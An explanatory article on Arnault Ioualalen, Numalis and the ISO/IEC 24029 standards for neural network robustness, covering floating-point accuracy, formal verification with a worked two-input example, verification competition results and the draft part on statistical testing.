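# Arnault Ioualalen and the standards for assessing neural network robustness

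## Ioualalen's path from floating-point accuracy to neural networks

Arnault Ioualalen is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Numalis, a French software company based in Montpellier. He is also the project editor of ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the rule the program follows, so nobody can check it line by line. This matters once engineers put a network into an aircraft or a medical device, where fog, a worn sensor or a bad microphone can produce inputs unlike those in the tests. The 24029 documents give manufacturers and assessors a shared way to find out beforehand how well the network performs under such conditions.

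Ioualalen earned master's degrees in computing research and mathematical research, then a doctorate in computer science, according to SIDO's *Arnault Ioualalen*, a short profile from a technology fair in Lyon. After teaching and doing research at the University of Perpignan Via Domitia, he founded Numalis in 2015 with Matthieu Martel, his doctoral supervisor. The firm began as an attempt to turn the doctoral work into an industrial product and first aimed to produce more accurate code for critical avionics, according to Numalis' *Ensuring technology serves society's best interests*. It began validating AI later. Numalis now works mainly for defence, aerospace, transport and healthcare, and sells a suite of tools called Saimple, according to the company profile published by World AI Cannes, an AI conference. Ioualalen also takes part in the work of AFNOR, the French national standards body,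 and contributes to the European standards meant to support the EU AI Act.

### Robustness and proof

In the draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC (2025) calls an AI system robust if it can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". Because this can't be tested as written, an assessor first has to describe the domain (the possible inputs the network is meant to handle) and then list the perturbations (the changes to an input that the network should withstand). For a system that transcribes spoken German, the draft's examples include distant speech in the background, noise from a cheap microphone and a corrupted audio file.

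Collecting noisy recordings and counting the mistakes measures the error rate on those recordings and gives an estimate for others. A formal method is a mathematical technique for trying to prove that a property holds for every input in the domain. It ends in a proof, a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or no conclusion.

Ioualalen has used abstract interpretation, a formal method, throughout his career. The analyst runs a calculation once on a set that encloses all the possible values, such as an interval, instead of on one value at a time. *Combining E-Graphs with Abstract Interpretation* (Coward, Constantinides and Drane, 2023) gives an example that shows the method's strength and weakness. If x is any number between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic treats the two x's in x − x as unrelated and returns the interval from −1 to 1. This result is safe because it contains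 the true answer, 0. But the interval is too wide to prove that x − x never exceeds 0.5, so much of the skill in the field goes into keeping the enclosures tight.

### How an ISO document comes about

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It shares its work on information technology with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, and their joint committee for artificial intelligence is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Any national body interested in a committee's subject has the right to join it. The national bodies send experts to working groups, which do most of the drafting, and each document has a project editor who writes the text and revises it as comments come in. The editor can argue for a wording like any other expert, but the text has to reflect the group's consensus, so a sentence in ISO/IEC 24029 can't be assumed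 to be Ioualalen's own opinion.

National bodies then vote. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, which govern the process, a draft International Standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A technical report needs only a simple majority because it is purely informative. It can survey methods and explain terms, but it can't contain requirements. A standard can contain both requirements, marked by "shall", and recommendations, marked by "should". The first part of the series is a technical report and the second is an International Standard. The December 2025 text of the third part is a draft sent to the national bodies for review and comment.

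### Why equal formulas give unequal results

Ioualalen's doctoral research was about the error that a computer introduces, even when its inputs are good, because it can't store most real numbers exactly.

A computer keeps a real number in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. Double precision, the usual format for scientific work, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones, and the machine rounds off whatever doesn't fit. This rounding breaks some familiar laws of arithmetic, so the way a sum is grouped can change the result. In double precision, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. Floating-point numbers of that size are 2 apart, so −10¹⁶ + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them, and the machine rounds it back to −10¹⁶. Both additions follow the IEEE 754 standard for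 floating-point arithmetic, which requires each one to return its exact result, correctly rounded.

Engineers call this absorption. A related problem is cancellation, where a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers and mostly rounding error remains. Martel's lecture slides, *Interprétation abstraite pour la précision numérique* (2012), illustrate it with the area of a very flat triangle with sides 9.00, 4.53 and 4.53. The textbook formula uses half the perimeter, which is 9.03. A machine that keeps only three digits gets 9.04, an error of about a tenth of a percent. The formula then subtracts the longest side, which leaves 0.04 instead of 0.03, an error of a third. The computed area is 2.71 instead of 2.34.

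Such errors are dangerous because, unlike division by zero, they don't trigger an exception that a program can catch. Numalis cites the American Patriot missile that went 600 metres off on 25 February 1991. The system's clock counted in tenths of a second, but 0.1 has no exact binary form, so the discrepancy grew for as long as the missile battery stayed switched on.

### Abstract Program Equivalence Graphs

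Since the result depends on how the programmer wrote the formula, one remedy is to rewrite it, but the number of possible versions makes this difficult. If the order of the two numbers in each addition is ignored, there are three ways to add three numbers and 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3) ways to add n numbers. For nine numbers, that is already about 2 million. Most programs also contain products, which allow further versions through factoring and expanding.

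In 2012, Ioualalen and Martel proposed a way to handle this in *A New Abstract Domain for the Representation of Mathematically Equivalent Expressions*. Their Abstract Program Equivalence Graph, or APEG, stores an exponential number of equivalent formulas in a structure of only polynomial size. It does this with abstraction boxes. A box holds one operator and a list of terms, say + and (b, c, d), and represents every order of adding those terms. A box with nine entries covers the 2 million sums. The entries can be constants, variables, whole expressions or further boxes, so the number of formulas represented grows quickly.

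In Martel's description, the tool starts from the formula as the programmer wrote it, drawn as a tree. It then adds alternatives beside the original by multiplying products out, pulling out common factors and moving minus signs inwards, mainly to create long runs of a single operator. Finally, it packs these runs into boxes and merges any box that sits directly inside another with the same operator. The structure leaves out some valid rewritings to stay small. But every formula it contains is mathematically equal to the original, so a bad choice can reduce accuracy without changing the program's meaning.

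Ioualalen and Martel (2013), in *Synthesizing accurate floating-point formulas*, next addressed how to pick a good formula out of the graph. This requires a measure of error that holds for all the inputs the program may receive, which they obtain by abstract interpretation. The user gives a range for each variable, and the analyser carries two intervals through the calculation, one that contains the machine's value and one that contains its difference from the exact value. For example, the error is at most 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 0.1 and 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 0.2. The error of their sum includes both of these and the rounding error of the addition, for a total of at most 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷.

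The tool uses this measure to search each box greedily. It tries every pair of terms, joins the pair whose sum has the smallest error bound, puts the result back in the box and repeats. On a box with a, b, c, d and e, it might join b and d first, then a and e, then c and (b + d), giving (a + e) + (c + (b + d)). Outside the boxes, it compares the alternatives at each operator. It can look several levels down before choosing, but the computation needed grows steeply with the depth. Because the method was designed to avoid trying every possibility, it doesn't guarantee the best formula, and a pair that looks good now may force a poor sum later.

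A tool called Sardana implements the method, and Martel's slides describe experiments that tested it on small cases. For each problem, the experimenters generated as many equivalent versions of the formula as they could, ran Sardana on each, and counted how many versions had each error bound before and after. This shows whether a good result depends on which version Sardana starts from. One group of tests used all 2 million versions of nine-term sums, with four mixtures of very large (around 10¹⁶), medium and very small (around 10⁻¹⁶) numbers. Another used (x − 1)ⁿ multiplied out, which gave 374,220 versions for n = 6, and a third used the standard series for the cosine, sine and logarithm.

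Ioualalen and Martel concluded that their approach improves accuracy significantly, but their experiments compared guaranteed bounds on the error, which may be much larger than the error in an actual run. The inputs were also of kinds that cause rounding problems, such as huge numbers among tiny ones or values close to a root, so the results don't show how often ordinary flight code would benefit.

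Sardana is also limited to arithmetic expressions and does not work on whole programs. In *Salsa*, Damouche and Martel set out to remove this limitation with a successor that handles assignments, conditionals and loops. They note that Herbie, another group's tool with the same purpose, has the same limitation but chooses its formulas by measuring the error on a set of random runs, whereas Sardana relies on static analysis (reasoning about the code without executing it).

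Newer tools such as Herbie store their candidate formulas in e-graphs. An e-graph groups equivalent expressions into classes and grows as the tool repeatedly applies rewrite rules, as Coward and colleagues describe. It is more flexible than an APEG because a developer can add almost any rule. However, its size depends on the rules and on when the tool stops, whereas the boxes in an APEG keep it small by design.

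### From formulas to networks

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A large network therefore consists largely of long sums, and their rounding errors vary with the order of addition, which depends on the chip and the software library. Developers also tend to train a network on powerful hardware and then install it on a smaller device that keeps fewer digits. The resulting differences are too small to matter for most inputs, but when two answers score almost the same, a rounding error can change which one the network outputs.

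The draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029 covers this in a clause on deployment. Assessors should use statistical methods to determine how a change of arithmetic or underlying technology affects the network, and should verify that the network still meets the thresholds from the earlier validation. One such threshold might concern stability, which is how far the output stays the same when the input changes. The assessment "shall" also take into account, wherever applicable, the change of arithmetic in each operator and the reordering of numerical expressions.

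The clause on reordering resembles the editor's doctoral work, since an APEG contains reordered expressions, but that is not evidence that Ioualalen added the clause. The committee is responsible for the text, and anyone who has moved a network from one chip to another has probably met the problem. The purposes also differ, because Sardana reorders a formula to make it more accurate, while an assessor following the clause checks whether someone else's reordering, probably done for speed, has caused any harm.

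Ioualalen and Martel later worked directly on the precision of neural networks. In 2019 they described a way to lower the precision of each neuron while keeping the loss in output quality within a percentage that the user chooses. They expressed this requirement as a system of linear constraints on integers, whose solution gives each neuron's new precision. A later paper by other researchers, *Neural Network Precision Tuning Using Stochastic Arithmetic*, used an existing tuning tool for the same purpose and found that the precision of several networks could be lowered "to some extent" while keeping them accurate enough.

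The older work and the newer also share a method. The paper *Sardana* makes the case for the tool of that name by starting from a user who must certify that a program is accurate enough for every valid input but can't try them all, which is why analysers use intervals and abstract interpretation. Anyone assessing a network that reads images has the same problem. Even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, and one interval per pixel covers a whole region of them in a single calculation.

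## Proving robustness: the first two ISO/IEC 24029 documents

The 24029 series began in March 2021 with TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), which surveys assessment methods and sorts them into three families. Statistical methods measure a network's performance on test data, for example how many faulty parts it misses on a production line. Formal methods aim to prove, say, that a controller never leaves its safety limits. Empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. ISO/IEC separates empirical from statistical methods because experts can disagree, whereas repeating a statistical test on the same data should give the same figure. No family measures robustness as a whole, so assessors usually combine them.

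The workflow has the same six steps for every method. For a network that looks for runways in images from an aircraft's camera, the manufacturer first states a goal, such as still finding the runway in light fog, and picks a metric for it. The team then plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome with that metric, interprets the results and decides whether the network has met the goal. If it hasn't, they return to whichever step was at fault, which may mean adding foggy images, changing the metric or revising the goal. Because a team could keep lowering the goal until the network passes, it matters that the plan is a written protocol. For the protocol's contents, ISO/IEC refers readers to the standard for clinical trials of medical devices.

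The goal has to specify the domain and the metrics as well as require robustness to inputs unlike the training data. Otherwise, a network might handle unusual inputs from its own domain perfectly and fail on everything from another.

ISO/IEC warns that neither stability nor robustness guarantees the other. A network that answers "no fault" for every engine would be perfectly stable, because its output never changes. It would be right 99% of the time in a new fleet where 1% of the engines have faults, but its accuracy would drop to 80% once a fifth of them had worn out. A runway detector could get 95% of images right in both clear weather and fog, but make its mistakes on different images. It would be robust because its accuracy held up, but unstable because the fog changed its answer on 10% of the images.

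ISO/IEC considers stability a strong indicator of robustness because it makes the output more predictable. But a proof of stability only shows that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

### Domains and properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, appeared in August 2023 and deals with formal methods. The assessor describes the network as a mathematical function and the requirement as a mathematical statement, then uses a formal method to try to find out whether the statement is true.

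This only works if the domain has clear limits, so the standard requires clearly defined attributes. For a system that captures faces, these might specify that a face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of it is visible. The attributes should have bounds even when the domain is unbounded. For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, but a developer can cap their length.

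Properties can be local or global. A local property covers inputs close to one test input. For example, if the network recognises a car in a photo, it should also recognise it in every version rotated by up to 5 degrees. Proving this gives no guarantee for other photos. A global property covers every possible input. Engineers can write one for a collision-avoidance network because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, whose realistic ranges they know. A single pixel has no such meaning, and it is hard to define which combinations of pixels make a valid image, so most verification is local.

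ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes four properties to check. One is stability, which requires the output to stay the same over the domain, as with the rotated car. The assessor can ask a closed question (does the answer hold for every rotation up to 5 degrees?) or an open one (what is the largest rotation for which it holds?). Stability suits classification, where the developer usually knows which answer should hold throughout the domain.

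The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. It suits networks that estimate a number. If a network predicts how many hours an engine part has left, the requirement might be that a 1% error in a temperature reading shifts the prediction by no more than ten hours. The note below the definition mistakenly describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", when under the definition it should be more likely. The later clause on sensitivity repeats the definition, so assessors can safely follow that and ignore the note.

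Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. An assessor might check that a network identifies vehicles mainly from pixels on the vehicle, such as the wheels. A network that relies on the road underneath could do well in tests and then miss a car parked on grass. A tool can compute the ranking, but people may still have to judge whether it is acceptable. Two networks can have very different rankings that are both acceptable, so ISO/IEC recommends agreeing beforehand on how to settle disputes, for instance by a vote.

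Reachability applies to a network that repeatedly acts on its surroundings. When a collision-avoidance network advises a turn, the aircraft moves, and its new position becomes part of the next input. The assessor has to add a model of the environment and check whether the aircraft can reach a collision from any of the permitted starting states. If the environment is partly random, the answer is a probability. Either way, the result depends on how well the model matches real flight. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate annual competition that tests tools on such closed loops.

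The standard allows several kinds of formal method. A solver combines the network and the negation of the requirement into one set of constraints, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. If there is none, the requirement holds. Abstract interpretation takes a set that contains all the inputs and propagates it through the network. Reachability analysis follows the network and its environment over many steps. Model checking explores the states of a finite model. For a recurrent network, which keeps a memory as it reads a sequence, that model can be a simpler automaton trained to imitate the network. The proof is then only as reliable as the automaton's imitation of the network.

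### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs is enough to show how a proof succeeds, fails or gets stuck. It uses ReLU, a very common function in neural networks, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = 2h1 − h2

and answers A if y is above 0 and B otherwise. For the input (1, 0.5), h1 and h2 are both 0.5, so y is 0.5 and the answer is A. Now suppose that a sensor error can shift each input by up to e in either direction. The stability property to prove is that y stays above 0 for every such input.

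With intervals, x1 lies between 1 − e and 1 + e, and x2 between 0.5 − e and 0.5 + e. For e up to 0.25, h1 and h2 then both lie between 0.5 − 2e and 0.5 + 2e. The lowest y these intervals allow combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which gives 2(0.5 − 2e) − (0.5 + 2e) = 0.5 − 6e.

The exact minimum is higher, at 0.5 − 4e. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged in this range, so the formula simplifies to y = x1 − 3x2 + 1, which is smallest when x1 = 1 − e and x2 = 0.5 + e.

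| e | Lower bound from intervals | Exact minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Intervals prove the property |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Intervals are inconclusive, but an exact method proves it |
| 0.15 | −0.4 | −0.1 | The property is false |

For e = 0.15, the input (0.85, 0.65) is a counterexample. At that input, h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.5, so y is −0.1 and the answer switches to B.

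At e = 0.1, no permitted input changes the answer, so the problem comes from the method. h1 is smallest only when x1 is low, and h2 is largest only when x1 is high, but interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as unrelated, just as it did the two terms in x − x. Urban, in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024), describes abstract interpretation as "sound by construction" but "generally not complete", meaning that its proofs are right but it can't prove everything that is true, as in this case.

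One common remedy is to cut the region into pieces, a method known as branch and bound. If the range of x1 at e = 0.1 is divided into four equal parts, intervals show that y is at least 0.05 in every part, which completes the proof. The other is to replace the box with a shape such as a zonotope, which tracks the uncertainty that neurons share. In this network, a zonotope would find the exact minimum straight away.

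Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative creates two cases, so fifty of them can create 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, combinations. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these, but *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, notes that the problem is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case.

### Numalis' Saimple

Saimple applies abstract interpretation to trained models, according to OECD's *SAIMPLE*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The user supplies the model, some data points and a type of noise. Numalis' *Neural network validation* says users can define their own noise with standard software libraries. This is useful because the noise from a worn lens or a vibrating camera rarely fits a textbook formula.

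Numalis illustrates the technique with a runway photo in a set of slides. Saimple builds an abstract shape that contains every noisy version of the photo and carries it through the layers of the network. The resulting shape contains every possible output, and usually some impossible ones. If all of it lies in the region for "runway", the classification is guaranteed. If part of it lies outside, the result is "not guaranteed", which isn't the same as a failure, as the small network showed at e = 0.1.

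Saimple also produces a map of the data points, with stable ones in blue and unstable ones in yellow, and images of the pixels that influenced a decision. One point on the map in the slides is labeled "Delta max: 0.00225", apparently the most noise for which the tool could guarantee the answer. The slides give no unit, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a little over half of one step on the usual scale of 256 shades. Numalis lists support for several kinds of neural network, support vector machines and decision trees, and applies the tool to images, time series and tables. Support for natural language is still in research and development.

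The most concrete use case with a figure is in Numalis' *Image processing*, where a camera's classifier is trained with 64-bit arithmetic but has to run on a device with only 16 bits, and its performance drops by 3.9%. Numalis argues that an earlier check with Saimple would have prevented the problem, because the tool could not guarantee the network's robustness to such a change. The example shows why the check is worth making, but the figure doesn't show how large a region Saimple can prove robust, or how quickly. Numalis' *Transform AI into a Controlled and Auditable Industrial Asset* also names clients such as Safran and SNCF and a project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, but a list of clients doesn't show how well the tool performs.

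Published comparisons of other verifiers come mainly from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked 7 tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13, but Saimple wasn't among them in either year. PyRAT, a French tool from the public research institute CEA-List that also uses abstract interpretation, came third both times. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) reports that it came second in 2024. These results don't show whether Saimple is better or worse than the ranked tools. A product listing from World AI Cannes attributes Saimple's fit with the standard to Numalis'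 chief executive having edited ISO/IEC 24029-2, which is a selling point for the company but doesn't show how well the tool performs.

### Scale and the space between test points

Critics of formal verification object that the proofs don't scale to useful networks and hold only near the inputs chosen for testing. In the standard, ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods "can have issues in terms of scalability" and that local guarantees don't extend to other samples, but maintains that the methods apply to all types of neural network.

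On scale, the 2026 results are better than the objection suggests. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It mainly works by carrying linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, so a competitive verifier no longer takes years to write. PyRAT solved 2,679. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries a quick proof, still solved 1,551.

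These figures don't mean that a manufacturer could verify 94% of real networks. The competitors propose many of the problems, vote on which ones belong in the main track, and can tune their tools to them. Some benchmarks leave out easy cases, which lowers the score, while others use networks that researchers have simplified to make a proof possible.

Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow a change to only a single pixel. The vision transformers, built on the architecture behind today's language models, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, but their self-attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds hard to find. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's designers cut these networks down to two or three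 layers. The reduced networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In 2026 the competitors voted this benchmark and VGG-16 into the main track, after leaving both in the secondary one the year before. The field is therefore moving towards harder networks, though it remains very far from language models with billions of parameters.

The language benchmark safeNLP shows how narrow a proof can be. A language model converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifiers check only the classifier, and only within a box around the numbers for some rewordings of the sentence, so another rewording may fall outside the box.

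Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained this way. One of them, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct answer was stable for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, including 14% of the checks on one wide network.

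The complaint about test points is stronger, at least for images, because many of the proved regions are tiny. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may move by only around a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. No number of such proofs can guarantee robustness throughout a building. An assessor can still use them to compare networks or find weak spots, but whether the next image will be safe depends on how well the test images represent real use.

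Formal proof offers the most for control networks with few inputs. The cersyve benchmark covers nine control tasks, such as keeping a system within safe limits, and two to six quantities describe each system's state. The property must hold for every state in a bounded space, including those that fall between test points. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but a small controller may not need more.

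Even then, the proof depends on the verifier being correct. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers use exact real numbers to model a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic. In 2025 some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers then fixed the software that checks counterexamples and classified borderline cases separately, but Ladner and colleagues accept that this can't settle such cases for every implementation.

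For networks that are too large for exact reasoning, some verifiers already use methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, includes one such method, which scales better because it draws conclusions from samples.

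## Measuring robustness: the draft third part on statistical methods

Formal proofs work best close to a test input or on small control networks, so they leave most of the domain of an image or speech network unexamined. The third part of the series, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, covers what an assessor can learn by sampling the rest. One reason ISO/IEC gives for it is the size of the input space. Real-world images and sensor readings vary too much to search exhaustively, but statistical methods can explore them more widely than proofs can. Sampling can find real counterexamples, but a run without failures doesn't guarantee that none exist.

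ISO/IEC began the project on 22 August 2023, the month the second part appeared. The vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still lists its status as "Close of voting", so it isn't yet a standard. If the draft passes, the national bodies normally vote again on a final draft, as ISO (2026) explains. The third part is the only unfinished part of the series in ISO's list of SC 42 projects, which includes no fourth part and no revision of the first two.

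Ioualalen's company, Numalis, sells formal proof. In its slides, it calls statistical methods "testing" and formal methods "proving", and writes that in critical applications "'probably' safe is unacceptable". That standard is hard to meet for systems that take input from a camera or microphone, because how well the test inputs represent real use is itself a statistical question.

### Inside and outside the domain

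The assessor has to state whether the test concerns in-domain or out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, such as background noise or technical terms borrowed from English. OOD robustness concerns conditions outside it, such as Austrian German. Users can learn from a test on Austrian speakers what to expect if they use the recogniser in Austria, though the test doesn't extend the intended use to Austria. If the manufacturer wants the system to hand over to a person when it receives unfamiliar speech, the assessor can also measure how reliably it detects such speech.

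A change in the proportions of speakers can also lower the score. In another example, the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of the actual speakers are men. If the recogniser got 96% of women's sentences right and 88% of men's, its score would fall from 92% to 89.6%, even though it handles every voice as before. ISO/IEC gives this example under OOD robustness but later discusses distribution shift under in-domain assessment, so assessors should state which data they regard as normal rather than rely on the label.

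The team also needs a list of perturbations, which it can draw up in two ways. Working top-down, it starts from the domain and breaks it into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. Working bottom-up, it starts from failures in the field and looks for causes that nobody had listed. ISO/IEC recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project and expects the team to adjust the list during development. Most manufacturers will need both approaches, because a top-down list contains only what the team thought of and field reports arrive after something has gone wrong. The assessor must test each perturbation separately where possible and then test meaningful combinations, since a car that copes with rain and with darkness may still fail in rain at night.

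### Five ways to measure robustness

The simplest measure is the drop in performance. The assessor runs the same evaluation under normal and abnormal conditions and subtracts one score from the other. If a recogniser gets 94% of German sentences right and 87% of Austrian ones, the drop is seven points, which is acceptable if the threshold is ten points but not if it is five. ISO/IEC considers this measure especially useful for OOD robustness. However, a small drop doesn't make a network good, since one that falls from 60% to 59% does better on this measure than one that falls from 95% to 90%.

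An average can also hide changed answers, as it did for the runway detector, which made its mistakes on different images in fog. A targeted test can catch these changes because it checks the response to each perturbed input. The result is the percentage of tests that fail, and the network passes if that percentage is below the threshold. The draft's examples come from CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 as a method for testing language software. The tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typos, or adds a random web address to a social media post, and checks that the output stays the same. If the network judges whether a text is positive or negative, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that its confidence in "positive" doesn't fall by more than a set amount. These tests don't need labelled answers.

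Separability metrics estimate the smallest perturbation that could change the network's answer. For the two-input network in the section on proofs, y starts at 0.5, and shifting both inputs by up to e lowers it by at most 4e, so the answer can't change until e reaches 0.125. The 4 is a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change near a given input. This constant is hard to calculate in a large network, so one method in the draft estimates it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums such as record floods. Because the estimate can be wrong, ISO/IEC recommends using the method only to compare models, and there is no pass mark.

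Statistical reliability engineering estimates the probability that an input drawn at random from a region will violate a property. The network passes if the estimate is below a critical probability set beforehand. Rare failures make the estimate difficult. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a million fails, plain random testing needs about 3 million tests without a failure. Multi-level splitting can estimate such small probabilities with far fewer tests. The tester might draw random inputs, keep the 10% closest to failing, generate new ones near those and repeat. If it takes six rounds to reach the failures, their probability is about one in a million.

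ISO/IEC also lists ways to measure how uncertain a network is. In Monte Carlo dropout, the tester runs the same input many times with different neurons switched off and measures how much the output varies. Little variation suggests that the answer is stable, though it can still be wrong.

Curvature analysis assumes that real data fill only a thin part of the input space. For example, photos of one car from every angle form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. The analyst measures how sharply the corresponding surface of outputs bends. Lower curvature suggests that changes to the input have less effect, so the network with the flatter surface counts as more robust. ISO/IEC again recommends the method only for comparing models, so it has no pass mark either.

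### The test data

The data an assessor needs depend on the measure. A common dataset is a collection of inputs like those the system will receive in use, to which software can add noise or typos. Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that differ only in the condition being tested, such as the same sentence recorded with a good microphone and with a cheap one, and are suited to targeted tests. Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, such as recordings from Germany and from Austria, and are suited to measuring a drop in performance.

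Separate collections are easier to find than matched pairs, but comparing them can give misleading results. If the German recordings come from a studio and the Austrian ones from mobile phones, the drop in performance reflects the microphones as well as the accent. ISO/IEC therefore requires the condition being tested to be the main difference between the two sets. The normal set must also represent the intended domain, and the organisation must document how it selected, generated or altered the data.

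Some of the draft's suggestions about data concern the training process rather than the finished network. In cross-validation, developers train the network several times on different parts of a dataset and compare the scores, which shows how much the outcome of training depends on the data. The particular network that the customer receives still has to be tested.

### Sampling the two-input network

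The two-input network shows how a statistical result differs from a proof. At e = 0.15 its stability property is false, with (0.85, 0.65) as a counterexample. The network's answer changes wherever x1 − 3x2 + 1 is 0 or less, which is a small triangle in one corner of the permitted square. The triangle's shorter sides are 0.1 and about 0.033 long, so its area is about 0.00167, compared with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the whole square. If a tester draws inputs uniformly at random from the square, about one in 54, or 1.9%, will violate the property. The network would therefore meet a limit of 5% violations but not a limit of 1%.

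The tester doesn't know the true failure rate and has to estimate it. The chance that 100 random tests all miss the triangle is (53/54)¹⁰⁰, or about 15%. If 300 tests produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a network that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. Further tests without a failure lower this limit but never bring it to zero. At e = 0.13, the property is still false, but only one input in 1,014 violates it, so 300 random tests would miss every violation about 74% of the time.

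The failure rate also depends on how the errors are distributed. If each sensor were always off by the full 0.15, with up and down equally likely, the network would fail one time in four.

A low failure rate under random noise is weak evidence of safety against an attacker, who doesn't need to sample at random. To measure adversarial robustness (how well a network withstands inputs designed to fool it), ISO/IEC suggests techniques such as the fast gradient sign method. This method finds whether raising or lowering each input value does more harm, then moves every value by the full amount in that direction. In this network, it goes straight to (0.85, 0.65).

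### Who sets the threshold

The draft's main weakness is that the organisation under assessment sets its own thresholds. ISO/IEC writes that a system "shall be considered robust" along a property if its result is below the threshold. A manufacturer could therefore call the two-input network robust by choosing 5% rather than 1%. The organisation has to choose before the assessment, so it cannot pick a number to fit the final result. But it can wait until development, after a baseline evaluation of performance, when it may already have a good idea of how well its network will perform.

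Acceptable risk depends on the use, which is a good reason not to fix the numbers in the standard. An error rate of 2% is a nuisance in software that takes notes at meetings, but it could kill someone if the software transcribes drug doses. A single threshold would be too strict for meeting notes or too lax for drug doses. ISO/IEC therefore bases the threshold on the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice.

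In return, the organisation must justify its thresholds in writing, document the domain and the risks to robustness, and explain its choice of data. If it breaks the results down by region of the domain, it must justify the breakdown, and the network must meet the threshold in each region. After release, the organisation must collect data from real use and test the network against the same thresholds, at a frequency that depends on the risk. These duties give an auditor or a customer something to challenge, but the draft doesn't require anyone outside the organisation to approve the threshold.

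A less obvious gap is that the draft sets no minimum confidence level or number of tests, although *Artificial intelligence*, an article from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes statistical approaches as testing that determines "a certain level of confidence in the results". For targeted tests, the draft compares the measured failure rate with the threshold, however few tests there were. With a threshold of 1%, the two-input network would pass about 15% of the time after 100 tests, and about 83% of the time after ten. Anyone who buys a network described as robust should ask how many tests it passed, as well as what the threshold was.

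### Language models

Targeted tests suit large language models better than proofs do, because the tester needs only the inputs and outputs. Each test takes more computation on a larger network, but it can still be run. The CheckList tests, for example, would run on a chatbot as well as on a small classifier.

The results are harder to interpret for chatbots. The draft's text examples check whether an output changes or a confidence score falls, which is easy when the output is a label. A chatbot may answer the same question in different words each time, and all of its answers may be good. A person or another model has to judge whether the meaning has changed, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured failure rate. It is also hard to describe everything a user might ask as a domain with bounded attributes.

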